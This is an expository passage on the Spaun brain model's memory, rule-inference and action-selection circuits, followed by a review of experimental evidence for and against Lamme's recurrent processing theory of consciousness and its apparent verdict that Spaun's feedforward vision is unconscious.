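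Eliasmith and colleagues therefore store each list through two pathways that decay differently, and add the results. *Biological cognition*, a draft book chapter from Eliasmith's laboratory, explains Xuan Choo's memory model, on which this design is based. In this model, each digit, already bound to its position, enters an input buffer and an episodic buffer at the same time. Both buffers are loops of the kind described above. The chapter identifies the input buffer with the cortex and the episodic buffer with the hippocampus, although Eliasmith and colleagues do not list the hippocampus among Spaun's brain areas.

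One parameter makes the representation in cortical memory fade. Choo set it to match an experiment in which people who could not rehearse a list recalled, after 15 seconds, about 65% of the items they had recalled immediately. Another parameter represents the extra rehearsal people give to the first few items, and he set it from counts of how often people rehearsed each item. He did not adjust either parameter to fit the list-recall experiments he then used to test the model.

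When Choo's group simulated the memory equations without neurons, the model failed to reproduce the human pattern of good recall at both ends of a list. Rescaling the vectors to a constant length did not help. The version with spiking neurons did reproduce the pattern, and the chapter attributes this largely to neuron saturation, which limits long vectors gently. The formula $T/(1-g)$ explains how a loop can hold a value for seconds, but it cannot predict which digit Spaun will forget because it leaves out both saturation and the second pathway.

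### How Spaun averages a rule

To complete the pattern 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?, Spaun has to infer that each number within a group is one more than the last. The transformation network compares vectors to find the relation between them, and its loop holds a running average of these relations.

The comparison works because of the way Spaun represents numbers. Eliasmith and colleagues build each number from the one before by binding it to the same vector, ADDONE:

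TWO = ONE ⊗ ADDONE

THREE = TWO ⊗ ADDONE

The relation between two neighbouring numbers is therefore itself a vector, and Spaun can recover it by reversing the binding. Nengo's *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture* gives the formula for circular convolution, the operation behind ⊗. With places in the vector counted from 0, it is

$u_i = \sum_{j=0}^{D-1} v_j\, w_{(i-j) \bmod D}$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors. To reverse the binding, one binds the result to an approximate inverse of $w$, written $w^+$, which keeps the first number of $w$ in place and lists the others backwards.

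Vectors of four numbers are enough to see this at work. Binding $(a, b, c, d)$ to $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ moves every number one place along and gives $(d, a, b, c)$. The inverse of $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ is $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, and binding the result to it moves everything back. Spaun's vectors are longer and look random, but the principle is the same:

TWO ⊗ ONE⁺ ≈ ADDONE

SIX ⊗ FIVE⁺ ≈ ADDONE

Each estimate is noisy, so the loop averages them to reduce the noise, and Stewart and colleagues say that accuracy improves with more examples. At the question mark, Spaun applies the average to the last number it saw, so FOUR ⊗ ADDONE gives FIVE. The method also works on whole lists. If Spaun sees 0 0 7 4 followed by 7 4, it stores each list as a single vector in a separate memory, and the transformation network computes the transformation from one to the other.

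Spaun learns the new rule without changing any connection strengths. The rule exists only as activity circulating in a loop, and this activity represents a relation between numbers or lists of numbers, without the shapes of the digits.

### The action-selection loop

The action-selection loop uses if-then rules. According to Stewart and colleagues, a rule can require one cortical area to contain a certain vector and another area to contain a second one. If both match, the rule can send a new vector to an area or let one area pass its contents to another.

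Activity in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives input from the cortex, represents how well each rule matches the current contents of the cortex. According to a book chapter by Eliasmith, the model's striatum has two kinds of inhibitory neuron, which have different dopamine receptors and project to different parts of the globus pallidus. One of those parts inhibits every rule except the best match. The best-matching rule changes the contents of the cortex through the thalamus, and the new contents become the next input to the striatum.

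When Spaun receives a picture of an A, for example, a rule puts a question mark in the memory that holds the current task. While the question mark is there, another rule sends the next symbol to the same memory, so a picture of a 1 selects the image recognition task. An opening bracket activates the route to general-purpose memory from the circuit that turns pictures into concepts, so a second picture of a 1 after the bracket is a digit to remember. Spaun treats the two pictures of a 1 differently, even if they are identical, because the loop has changed Spaun's memory in between.

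When Spaun counts, it repeats this loop several times without any new image. To add 3 to 4, it keeps the current number in one memory, the number of steps required in another, and the number of steps taken in a third. The rules change the first memory from 4 to 5, 6 and 7, then stop the count and send the result to the arm. Each step takes about 419 milliseconds. People counting silently take about 344 milliseconds per step, but their times vary enough to include Spaun's.

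Because all tasks share these circuits, new rules require few additional neurons. Eliasmith and colleagues report that the fluid reasoning task adds only 900 neurons, all in the basal ganglia and thalamus, whereas another working memory would need about 200,000.

A rule of this form could have a visual layer as its destination if the designers had provided a connection to one. In the rules that Stewart and colleagues list, vision only supplies information, and the destinations are memory areas and the motor system.

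### Following a list through the model

Stewart and colleagues show Spaun memorising the list 4, 3, 2, 6. Spaun first sees A, 3 and an opening bracket, which set the task and open the route to memory. It then sees the digits one by one, a closing bracket and, about 2.4 seconds after the start, a question mark that signals it to answer.

For the handwritten 4, the model goes through these steps:

| Step | Form of the information | Does the handwriting affect it? |
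|---|---|---|
| The image arrives | 784 pixel values | Yes |
| The visual layers compress it | A visual pointer of fifty numbers | Yes |
| An associative memory matches it to a known concept | FOUR | No, if Spaun recognises the digit correctly |
| A circuit binds it to its position | FOUR ⊗ P1 | No |
| Working memory adds it to the list | FOUR ⊗ P1, then + THREE ⊗ P2, and so on | No |

When Spaun maps the visual pointer to a concept, the concept does not preserve the style of the handwriting. A narrow 4 and a wide 4 produce different visual pointers, but Spaun maps both to the concept FOUR.

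The concept's vector is longer than the picture's, with 512 numbers in the full model compared with 50 at IT. But it carries less information about the input image, because identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. The loops of serial memory therefore maintain the identity and order of the digits, with some noise, but no information about how they were drawn.

When the question mark appears, the basal ganglia change how information is routed. Spaun recovers the digits from memory one at a time, matches each to a motor command and writes the digit in its default style. If it cannot identify an item, it writes a dash and continues with the list.

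### Keeping the style of the digit

Copy drawing is the exception, because Spaun has to reproduce a looped 2 as a looped 2 and so cannot replace the visual pointer with TWO. Eliasmith and colleagues say that the circuit for turning pictures into concepts serves most tasks but not this one, which depends on the visual features.

Stewart and colleagues gave Spaun five ways of drawing each digit. They paired each drawing movement with the visual pointer of a matching image, and calculated connections that turn the pointer into the movement. For a new image, the connections produce a movement by extending the pattern of the known examples. In a simplified case, a single number in the pointer might be 0.2 for a 2 with a straight base and 0.8 for one with a full loop. A new 2 with a value of 0.65 would then produce a movement three-quarters of the way from the straight version to the looped one.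 Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the copies are not perfect, but the copies follow the slant of the digits and the position of their loops.

Spaun needs a visual memory to reproduce a digit's style, because it does not start drawing until the question mark appears. By then the image of the digit has been gone for 150 milliseconds and IT's response to it has almost disappeared, so some other part of the model must have stored the style.

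In the rule for this task, Stewart and colleagues send "the pattern in working memory" through the connections that produce the drawing movement. Those connections take visual features as input, so at least one memory network must hold such features. Eliasmith and colleagues say that some of Spaun's memories store vectors without binding them to anything, and such a network could hold the fifty numbers unchanged. Neither paper identifies which network holds the features.

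### A loop at the top of the visual hierarchy

A memory for the visual pointer could be a gated network, which takes in new values only while a gate is open. With a gate $s$ that is 1 when open and 0 when closed, the earlier equation becomes

$T \frac{dx}{dt} = -(1-g)x + su$

Here $u$ is the output of the top visual layer. The gate is open while the digit is on the screen and then closes. The loop keeps a copy of the digit's features while IT responds to the next image.

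It is unconfirmed whether Spaun 2.0 has a memory of this kind. In the summary of his thesis, Choo reports changes that improved the model's accuracy on the working memory task and two reasoning tasks, but neither the summary nor the introductory notes to the *Spaun2.0* code mention a separate memory for visual features. The source files would show whether the model has one.

Such a memory is a borderline case for recurrent processing theory. It would hold visual information, and its loop could be next to IT. Lamme counts horizontal connections within an area as local recurrence, so a loop among IT neurons might qualify. But this loop would send nothing down to V4, V2 or V1. It would also only maintain the fifty numbers for longer, without using them to group features or reinterpret the image.

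A modeller can also change how this loop is classified by renaming it. Spaun has recurrence in a sensory area if she calls the memory population part of IT, but the same neurons and connections count as working memory if she calls it part of prefrontal cortex. Lamme's distinction depends on what the areas do in a brain, and a label in a simulation is weak evidence of that.

Later work in the same architecture has gone further with visual memory. *A Cognitively Plausible Visual Working Memory Model* (Penzkofer, Furlong and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, separate from Spaun, of how people remember colours and places. It simulates people who memorise up to eight coloured squares and, a second later, reproduce the colour at one location. The model matches human behaviour with three adjustable parameters, including the rate of memory decay.

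### Routing a picture and changing it

In the published design, the action-selection loop changes which part of Spaun receives the output of IT. This differs from top-down feedback to vision, which would change the output itself or the activity in the layers below IT.

The three-pixel unit described earlier had inputs that added up to 2, which gave it a value of 0.88. If the basal ganglia block the route from vision to memory, memory receives nothing, but the unit's value is still 0.88. A feedback signal from a higher layer would change that value because it would be added to the unit's inputs. With the same image on the screen, a signal of +1 would raise the value to 0.95, and a signal of −2 would lower it to 0.5.

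One could test this by showing the running model the same handwritten 4 in the copy drawing and image recognition tasks. The symbol before the 4 is an opening bracket in both, so any trace of the previous image would be almost the same. If the loops only route information, IT should respond to the 4 the same way on average in both tasks, while memory and the arm behave differently. A consistent difference in IT would be evidence of feedback that the papers do not describe.

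Eliasmith and colleagues say that Spaun's attention is fixed, and they refer to a separate model of attention that they could add to Spaun. They do not present routing as visual attention.

Spaun's decisions can still affect later activity in its V1 through the outside world. In the reinforcement learning task, Spaun writes its choice and then sees a 1 if it has won a reward or a 0 if it has not. Choosing the best option raises the chance of seeing a 1 from 12% to 72%. This influence travels through Spaun's arm and the experimenter's display. A purely feedforward network that plays a video game affects its own input in the same way.

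## Experiments on feedforward and recurrent activity in the brain

Eliasmith and colleagues describe no signal in Spaun that would change a V1 unit's response after the higher layers have processed the image. V1 neurons in monkeys do change their response in this way, and Lamme and colleagues found that this late activity is weaker when the animal fails to notice what is on the screen.

This finding and similar ones in people are the experimental basis for Lamme's claim that seeing becomes conscious through recurrent processing. Other researchers have since used magnetic pulses and drugs to interfere with the late activity directly, but their results are harder to interpret.

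### Figure-ground modulation in monkeys

In the classic experiments, monkeys look at a square patch of oriented lines on a background of lines with the opposite orientation. A V1 neuron responds to only a small part of the screen, and the experimenters can arrange the display so that this part contains the same lines whether it lies inside the square or outside it. If the neuron still responds differently in the two cases, its response must depend on information from elsewhere in the image.

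*Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes how the response developed in the recordings that Lamme and Roelfsema discussed. Neurons in V1 responded to line orientation about 40 milliseconds after the display appeared, to the boundaries of the square at about 80 milliseconds, and to the square as distinct from its background at about 120 milliseconds. When experimenters removed the visual areas above V1, the neurons still responded to orientation and boundaries but no longer distinguished the square from the background. Figure-ground modulation therefore depends on the higher areas.

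In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001) compared V1 responses to conspicuous stimuli that monkeys saw with responses to those they missed. When the monkeys missed a stimulus, only the part of the response after 100 milliseconds was weaker. The researchers also found that this later activity lies between the purely sensory stages and the stages at which an animal decides or moves, so it was not just preparation for a response.

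The comparison is strong because both sides use the same kind of stimulus, but the brain may not be in the same state. In *Internal State of Monkey Primary Visual Cortex (V1) Predicts Figure–Ground Perception*, Supèr, van der Togt and colleagues (2003) linked the state of V1 to whether the animal perceives the figure. Inattention might lead to both weak feedback and a missed figure, without the weak feedback causing the miss.

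A network can also produce a figure-ground signal without recurrence. In *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010) built a three-layer feedforward network of spiking neurons that separates figures from backgrounds through surround inhibition, in which neurons responding to the surrounding parts of the image reduce a neuron's response. The evidence for feedback in monkeys therefore comes from removing the higher areas, and a similar signal in a model like Spaun would prove little about whether its connections are feedforward or recurrent.

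*General and specific consciousness* notes that feedforward processing continues without recurrent processing in anaesthetised animals, as Lamme would expect. The paper defends a different theory, first-order representationalism, which it argues is equally compatible with Lamme's evidence. Anaesthetics also affect far more than the feedback to V1, so the loss of consciousness could have many other causes.

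### Masking in monkeys and people

Backward masking lets experimenters make an image invisible instead of waiting for the animal to miss it. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse reported in 2002 that a mask abolishes figure-ground modulation in monkey V1. According to *General and specific consciousness*, masking suppresses recurrent processing but leaves the feedforward sweep largely intact.

Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007) extended the claim to people in *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex*, where "reentrant" means much the same as recurrent. They linked the brain's early electrical response to masked images that people reported not seeing. Kozuch describes a later study by Fahrenfort's group, in which signs of recurrent processing between IT and earlier visual areas predicted whether people saw a face. These signs were synchronised electrical activity and a closer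 correlation between the areas' activity in a brain scanner. Both are indirect evidence, because neither method records signals passing along a particular connection.

The timing of masking fits the theory. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig estimate that signals take about 60 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the human visual cortex and about 15 more to go from V1 to V2. Feedback from V2 therefore cannot begin until about 75 milliseconds after the image appears, and researchers usually place recurrent activity between 100 and 150 milliseconds. A mask that follows the image by 50 milliseconds would reach V1 at about 110 milliseconds, just as feedback about the image should be arriving.

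However, this timing does not show that lost feedback makes the image invisible. Some models explain masking through inhibition between neighbouring neurons, without any recurrent loop between areas, and Michel and Doerig think these models do at least as well. Kozuch mentions a result that seems harder for a purely feedforward account to explain. When Ro and colleagues (2003) applied a magnetic pulse to early visual areas 100 to 140 milliseconds after the mask, people could see the first image again. Kozuch thinks the pulse interrupted the recurrent processing of the mask before the mask could replace the image.

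Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, used a display that let them look for feedforward and recurrent activity in the same image. The display has three discs, each with a wedge cut out. If the wedges line up, people see a bright triangle whose edges are not in the image (the Kanizsa illusion). Three other elements can also line up, but without creating an illusory surface. The whole display can also be turned upside down, which changes the contrast at the top and bottom.

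The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a classifier to identify which features were present from that activity. A score of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance. Twenty-nine men took part in the first experiment and 27 new participants in the second.

| Feature | Process it is meant to reflect | Best decoding, experiment 1 | Drop due to masking, experiment 1 | Drop due to masking, experiment 2 |
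|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | Feedforward | 86 ms | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Alignment of the other elements | Horizontal connections | 242 ms | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Illusory triangle | Top-down feedback | 273 ms | 0.123 | 0.069 |

In both experiments, masking hardly affected the decoding of contrast but greatly reduced the decoding of the triangle. This is close to what Lamme's theory predicts, because seeing the triangle requires the brain to combine information from separate parts of the image.

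Noorman and colleagues acknowledge that scalp recordings cannot directly show whether activity is feedforward or recurrent. Timing alone also would not distinguish horizontal connections from feedback. In the second experiment, decoding of alignment peaked at 297 milliseconds, later than decoding of the triangle, which peaked at 266 milliseconds.

In *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Jeroen van Boxtel dispute the claim that conscious vision always needs recurrence. They suggest that a person can consciously perceive the gist of a scene, for example that it shows a beach, through feedforward processing alone. Lamme agrees that the feedforward sweep extracts complex information quickly. But when the brain has identified a beach within 150 milliseconds, the person may not yet experience one, and by the time she says she does,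 recurrent activity has long since begun. To support their claim, Tsuchiya and van Boxtel would need a case in which a person sees the gist without recurrent processing.

### Activity from images that people do not see

Tsuchiya and van Boxtel also doubt that recurrent processing is enough for consciousness. They point to perceptual suppression, in which an image stays in front of the eye but disappears from experience, usually because the other eye is seeing something different. In their view, recordings made during suppression show recurrent processing in the visual cortex for objects that the subject does not see. If they are right, these recordings are a counterexample to Lamme's claim that local recurrence is sufficient.

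Kozuch reviews brain-scanning studies that critics have used in the same way, and finds that visual areas respond much less when the image is unseen. When Dehaene and colleagues masked written words in 2001, activity fell to 19% of its unmasked level in the visual cortex beyond V1, to 9% in the fusiform cortex (a higher visual region), and to 5% in the frontal and parietal areas. In a study of rivalry between the eyes, a suppressed pattern of stripes produced about 10% of the response to a visible one. Kozuch takes these reductions to suggest that the unseen images never entered recurrent processing.

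His reply shows that these studies do not refute the theory, but he cannot use this kind of evidence to show much more than that. Scanners measure changes in blood flow over several seconds, and they would record a weaker signal whether recurrence had stopped, recurrence had only weakened, or the feedforward response had shrunk. If a tenth of the usual response could still contain recurrent processing, a defender of the theory has to say how much recurrence is enough for consciousness.

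Recordings from single areas have a related problem. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) showed monkeys an image in one eye and then flashed a conflicting image to the other, which normally makes the first image disappear. A small part of V1 activity changed with the suppression in both awake and anaesthetised monkeys. An anaesthetised monkey presumably sees neither image, so this kind of modulation does not require conscious vision.

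The effect survives anaesthesia, so local circuits in V1 are a plausible source. Lamme leaves open whether horizontal connections within one area are sufficient for experience. If the V1 circuits include recurrent horizontal connections, the result is evidence that they are not sufficient. His claim about feedback from higher areas is unaffected, because anaesthesia tends to block that feedback.

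### Magnetic pulses to V1 and V5

Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head to send a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex below. Depending on where and how it is applied, the pulse can interfere with processing or itself produce a sensation. Unlike recording, stimulation can show that activity in a region affects what people see.

In an early study by Amassian and colleagues (1989), a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, delivered 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, stopped people from seeing the image. Kozuch considers this too late to affect the feedforward sweep and concludes that the pulse interrupted recurrence. Critics reply that such pulses may arrive early enough to disturb the sweep.

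Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh avoided this problem in 2001 by starting the activity in the cortex instead of the eye. They stimulated V5, a visual area that specialises in motion, which made people see a moving flash of light called a phosphene. When they applied a second pulse to V1 about 25 milliseconds later, people no longer saw the flash. Because the flash did not come from the eye, the V1 pulse could not have worked by blocking a visual signal on its way up to V5.

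The simplest explanation is that activity in V5 has to affect V1 before a person experiences motion. The experiment is the clearest evidence that top-down feedback matters for experience, and Kozuch treats it as the main experiment supporting the theory. But it supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Lamme's. It suggests that V5 must send signals to V1, but doesn't show that V1 must send any back. If V1 passed the information to another region instead, the same pulse would still have removed the flash.

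#### Seeing without V1

Damage to V1 often leaves people with blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can answer questions about what is there better than chance. The theory's explanation is that areas such as V5 still receive some visual information from below the cortex but cannot exchange signals with V1.

However, some people with V1 damage do have visual experiences. People with Riddoch syndrome experience fast movement in the blind part of their visual field, without shape or colour. A patient known as GY, who lost V1 on one side of the brain, saw no flash when experimenters stimulated V5 on the damaged side alone. He did see one when they stimulated V5 on both sides, but only if they stimulated the damaged side first.

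Kozuch revises the theory to accommodate these cases. He limits it to simple visual properties such as brightness, shape and motion, and says that such a property is conscious if and only if loops between early and middle visual areas represent it "in the right way". V1 is normally needed to start these loops, but other routes can sometimes replace it. In GY's case, the loop may have run between the left and right V5.

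Kozuch's proposal makes a testable prediction. In a healthy person, a pulse to V1 removes the flash that a pulse to V5 on the same side would otherwise produce. If V5 on the opposite side can take the place of V1, then stimulating that area too might bring the flash back. Without tests like this, defenders could make "in the right way" fit almost any result by saying that an unconscious loop was of the wrong kind.

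#### Early and late pulses compared

If the feedforward sweep is unconscious and later recurrence is conscious, then early pulses should mainly affect what people can do without seeing, and late pulses what they see. Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020), in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, tested this prediction with 50 people, who each spent 8 to 12 hours on the experiment. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses.

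Participants looked at flickering visual noise, in which an arrow appeared for 20 milliseconds on half of the trials. A quarter of the trials contained a different shape, and the rest contained only noise. After each trial, participants said whether they had consciously seen the arrow and whether they had seen anything at all. They also had to say whether the arrow pointed left or right, guessing if necessary.

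The researchers measured conscious detection as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Someone who reports the arrow on 60% of the trials where it appears and on 10% of the other trials scores 0.5. They adjusted the arrow's brightness for each person so that the score without stimulation was about 0.5.

Every stimulated trial included a pulse at 110 milliseconds, because earlier work had found that a pulse around then suppresses awareness while leaving some ability to guess. Four-fifths of the trials included a second pulse, either early (at 30 or 70 milliseconds) or late (at 150 or 190). For comparison, participants did an equal number of trials with the coil turned so that hardly any of its magnetic field entered the head.

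The pulse at 110 milliseconds lowered conscious detection by 0.08 on its own. People who denied seeing anything still guessed the direction correctly 65% of the time, although the pulse had reduced this figure by 9 percentage points. The added pulses had the following effects:

| Measure | What it captures | Early pulses compared with late ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen discrimination | Correct guesses after denying having seen anything | 0.03 lower; the 30 ms pulse gave a score 0.08 lower than the 190 ms pulse |
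| Conscious detection | Correct detections minus false alarms | 0.06 lower |
| Response bias | Willingness to report the arrow whatever appeared | 0.03 lower |
| Awareness without identification | Reporting the arrow but getting its direction wrong | No clear difference |

The result for unseen discrimination agrees with Lamme's theory, although the evidence was weak until the researchers compared the 30 and 190 millisecond pulses directly. The result for conscious detection is the opposite of what they expected from the theory. Allen and colleagues conclude that early activity has more to do with perception, and later activity with the decision to report.

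A defender of the theory can reply that recurrent activity depends on the feedforward sweep, so an early pulse that disrupts the sweep will also disrupt the recurrent activity that follows. Allen and colleagues anticipate this reply, but find it hard to maintain a distinction between activity that merely enables consciousness and activity that constitutes it. But the distinction is not unusual. For example, cutting the optic nerve causes blindness, yet nobody concludes that visual experience takes place there.

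The pulse at 110 milliseconds also weakens the test, because it was present in both the early and late conditions and probably interfered with recurrence in both. There may therefore have been little recurrence left for the late pulses to disrupt. Allen and colleagues note that they compared relative amounts of disruption. Their coil was 90 millimetres wide and affected a large area, so the effects cannot be attributed to V1 alone. Their experiment rules out a simple account of timing in which early interference spares conscious vision, but it does not rule out the theory that recurrence is the conscious part of the process.

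Other pulse experiments have also had mixed results. Hurme, Koivisto and colleagues concluded in 2017 that early V1 activity is necessary for both conscious and unconscious vision, while late activity is necessary only for conscious vision, as Lamme would predict. When they studied motion in 2019, they found that both kinds of vision needed V1 during the feedforward sweep and during early feedback.

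### Blocking the receptors

Drugs can separate feedforward from recurrent signals in a way that magnetic pulses cannot, if the two kinds of signal use different receptors. Most excitatory connections in the cortex release glutamate. The receiving neuron may detect it with AMPA receptors, which act quickly, or NMDA receptors, which act more slowly.

In *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1*, Self, Kooijmans and colleagues (2012) applied small amounts of blocking drugs directly to the V1 of monkeys. A drug that blocks AMPA receptors strongly reduced the neurons' response to the image but did not affect figure-ground modulation. Drugs that block NMDA receptors reduced figure-ground modulation. One of these, APV, slightly weakened the response to the image, and another, ifenprodil, increased it.

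With ifenprodil, the neurons responded more strongly overall but distinguished less between figure and background, so a general loss of activity cannot explain the weaker distinction. The study establishes a chemical difference between two parts of the V1 response, which future experiments on perception could use, but it does not show that the monkeys stopped seeing figures.

Some feedback depends more on NMDA receptors than other feedback does. When a monkey pays attention to something, V1 neurons that respond to it fire more, and researchers generally assume that this also requires feedback from higher areas. *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1* reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, blocking NMDA receptors in two monkeys did not remove this increase in firing. Blocking them did remove other effects of attention, including the reduction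 in the variability of the neurons' responses. NMDA receptors are therefore not a reliable way to identify feedback connections.

#### NMDA blockers in people

The first human studies used ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors. *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* found that the drug makes it harder to combine visual features, a process the theory attributes to recurrence. But ketamine also causes sedation and dissociation and acts on several other chemical systems, any of which could make people worse at a visual task.

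Noorman and colleagues therefore used memantine, an NMDA blocker with much milder side effects. Each participant took 20 milligrams on one day and a placebo on another, and neither participants nor experimenters knew which was which. Memantine made the illusory triangle easier to decode in both experiments, although the researchers had expected it to interfere with feedback and make the triangle harder to decode. Decoding of contrast did not change.

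They offer several possible explanations. Memantine may act mainly on NMDA receptors in inhibitory neurons, which would increase activity elsewhere, or it may make responses less variable and so easier for a classifier to recognise. It also blocks some non-glutamate receptors. The drug's effect was statistically significant only for unmasked triangles that participants were attending to, but the statistical evidence that attention made a difference was inconclusive.

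Memantine did not make people better at detecting the triangle. One might expect some difference in their reports if clearer decoding meant stronger recurrence and stronger recurrence meant more vivid experience, but participants in the second experiment already detected nearly all the unmasked triangles, so they had little room to improve. The study supports a link between NMDA receptors and the processing of illusory figures, but provides very little evidence about whether that processing is conscious.

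#### The same receptors in Spaun

Eliasmith and colleagues give Spaun's recurrent connections NMDA receptors, with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, and most of its other connections AMPA receptors, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. This resembles the division that Self and colleagues found in V1, but the recurrent connections are in different places. The NMDA receptors studied in the monkey affect how V1 processes a figure, whereas those in Spaun mainly keep information in memory.

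One can see the difference by imagining a drug that weakens every NMDA connection in Spaun by 10%. A feedback gain of 0.99, which fits Spaun's memory, would fall to 0.891, and the time constant of the memory would become

$\tau = \frac{50\ \text{ms}}{1 - 0.891} \approx 460\ \text{ms}$

instead of 5 seconds. Two seconds after seeing a digit, Spaun would retain about 1% of the stored signal rather than 67%. Yet the activity of V1, V2, V4 and IT while the digit was on the screen would be the same as before, because the published design gives those layers no recurrent connections to weaken. The drug would cause amnesia in Spaun without affecting its vision, while Self and colleagues changed the visual response itself.

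Real NMDA receptors are slow, and their response also depends on voltage. They let much current through only when the receiving neuron is already partly active, which suits a feedback signal that strengthens an existing response. The simplified equation for Spaun's memory includes the receptors' speed but not their dependence on voltage. Even the speed is approximate, since Noorman and colleagues give a decay time of about 100 milliseconds, twice the value in Spaun.

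### When a later image changes an earlier one

If a red disc appears for 20 milliseconds and a green disc immediately replaces it, people see a single yellow disc. The brain must have registered the red disc, since it contributes to the yellow, but nobody reports seeing red. This is consistent with Lamme's theory, in which the feedforward sweep can register each colour unconsciously before recurrent processing combines them into a conscious yellow at about 100 milliseconds.

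Michel and Doerig argue that the same kind of effect can last far too long for this explanation. Their examples use verniers, pairs of vertical bars, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) showed five people two verniers in quick succession, for 30 milliseconds each, with opposite offsets. The observers saw one almost straight vernier. A magnetic pulse 45 to 95 milliseconds after the first vernier appeared made the second one dominate what they saw. Later pulses, up to 370 milliseconds, made the first one dominate.

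According to Michel and Doerig, this means the brain kept separate representations of the two verniers for about 370 milliseconds. Local recurrence should have begun by 150 milliseconds. If people were never conscious of the separate verniers, a representation can take part in local recurrence for a couple of hundred milliseconds without becoming conscious.

Kozuch replies that there may have been no separate representations. Two conflicting verniers shown so close together could suppress each other, leaving information too unstable to count as a representation until the brain has combined them. Scharnowski and colleagues preferred this interpretation themselves. On this view, the late pulses changed information that the brain was still combining into a percept.

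The reply works less well for the other main example, from Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019). They showed a central line followed by pairs of lines further and further out, which people see as two streams moving apart. If the central line is a vernier, people see its offset in the moving stream. But if a later line has the opposite offset, the two offsets cancel out and people see neither. This happened at intervals of up to 290 milliseconds for every observer and up to 450 milliseconds for half. Observers could not separate the offsets even when the researchers told them what to look for.

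People can easily report the first offset when no opposite one follows. Michel and Doerig infer that the first offset must be enough to trigger local recurrence, and the visual system cannot predict that an opposite offset will follow. Mutual suppression is plausible for verniers 30 milliseconds apart, but by 400 milliseconds the first has had plenty of time to enter a recurrent loop unopposed. Kozuch's "in the right way" clause allows a further condition, such as a requirement that the loop last longer for some stimuli. Such a condition would save the theory, but it would also mean that local recurrence can last for about 300 milliseconds without producing an experience.

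### Experience that people cannot report

Lamme could instead say that people do experience the first offset but lose it before they can report it. Block makes a similar argument about George Sperling's experiments, in which people briefly saw about twelve letters and could name only three or four. They could name the letters in any row, though, if a signal after the display told them which row to report. Block concludes that they had experienced all the letters but could access only a few, so that phenomenal consciousness "overflows" access.

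Michel and Doerig accept that this is an appealing interpretation of Sperling's results, where there were too many letters to hold in working memory. But the vernier observers had only one simple feature to detect, right in front of them, and gave it their full attention. Claiming that they experienced it anyway requires a much stronger form of overflow.

It would also create a problem for Lamme's interpretation of masking. In 2015 he argued that masked images must be invisible, because an attentive observer would have no reason not to report one. But an attentive observer would have no reason not to report the verniers either. If Lamme distrusts reports about the verniers, he has no obvious reason to trust reports about masked images. Someone who thinks the feedforward sweep is already conscious could then claim that people experience masked images too. Lamme's argument from the unity of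 vision would be unaffected, because it does not rely on masked images, but he would lose much of the experimental evidence linking recurrence to experience.

All the experiments in people and monkeys face some version of this difficulty, because researchers have to use behaviour to decide which images the subjects saw, and behaviour can change for reasons other than a change in experience. For example, Allen and colleagues found that late pulses made people more willing to say they had seen an arrow, whether or not there was one. Their measure of awareness without identification has a similar weakness. A person who reports an arrow but gets its direction wrong may have experienced more than she could access, or she may have been mistaken. Allen and colleagues concede that the measure may not capture what Block means by phenomenal consciousness.

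*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment on illusory triangles. It compares masking with the attentional blink, in which people miss a second target because they are still occupied with one they saw a fraction of a second earlier. The researchers matched the two conditions on how well people performed and how well they could judge their own accuracy.

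Masking nevertheless abolished the neural processing specific to the illusion, while the attentional blink left it intact. Later activity, between 375 and 475 milliseconds and further forward on the scalp, was impaired equally in both conditions and closely tracked people's performance.

Lamme would naturally interpret this to mean that people experience the triangle during the attentional blink but cannot access it, and do not experience it at all when it is masked. A global workspace theorist would say that people do not consciously see the triangle in either case, and that only the later activity reflects consciousness. Asking participants whether they saw a triangle cannot settle which interpretation is right, because both predict the same answers.

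## Whether the theory would count Spaun's vision as unconscious

Lamme's theory seems to imply that Spaun does not consciously see the digits it reads. The argument is short:

1. A system consciously sees an image only if its sensory areas process that image recurrently.
2. Spaun's sensory areas process each image in one upward pass, without recurrence.
3. So Spaun does not consciously see.

No one appears to have published an assessment of Spaun under recurrent processing theory. The verdict is therefore inferred from Lamme's account of brains and Eliasmith and colleagues' description of their model. The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "recurrently" has the same meaning in each.

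The first premise relies only on the theory's claim that recurrence is necessary for experience, not on Lamme's more disputed claim that local recurrence is sufficient. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* also separates the two claims, finding strong evidence that recurrence may be necessary but calling it unclear whether recurrence is enough. The second premise depends on published descriptions of Spaun, and a downward connection in the model's source code would refute it.

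The conclusion also applies only to Spaun's vision. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, Lamme's theory predicts that purely feedforward artificial networks will stay unconscious however intelligent they become. This prediction does not cover Spaun as a whole, because its memory and action-selection circuits are recurrent.

### A combination that Lamme's stages leave out

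Spaun's vision resembles Lamme's deep feedforward stage, in which the sweep of activity reaches frontal areas and prepares an action. In the survey by Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme says that even at this stage, an image a person never sees can activate frontal areas and make them hold back a response.

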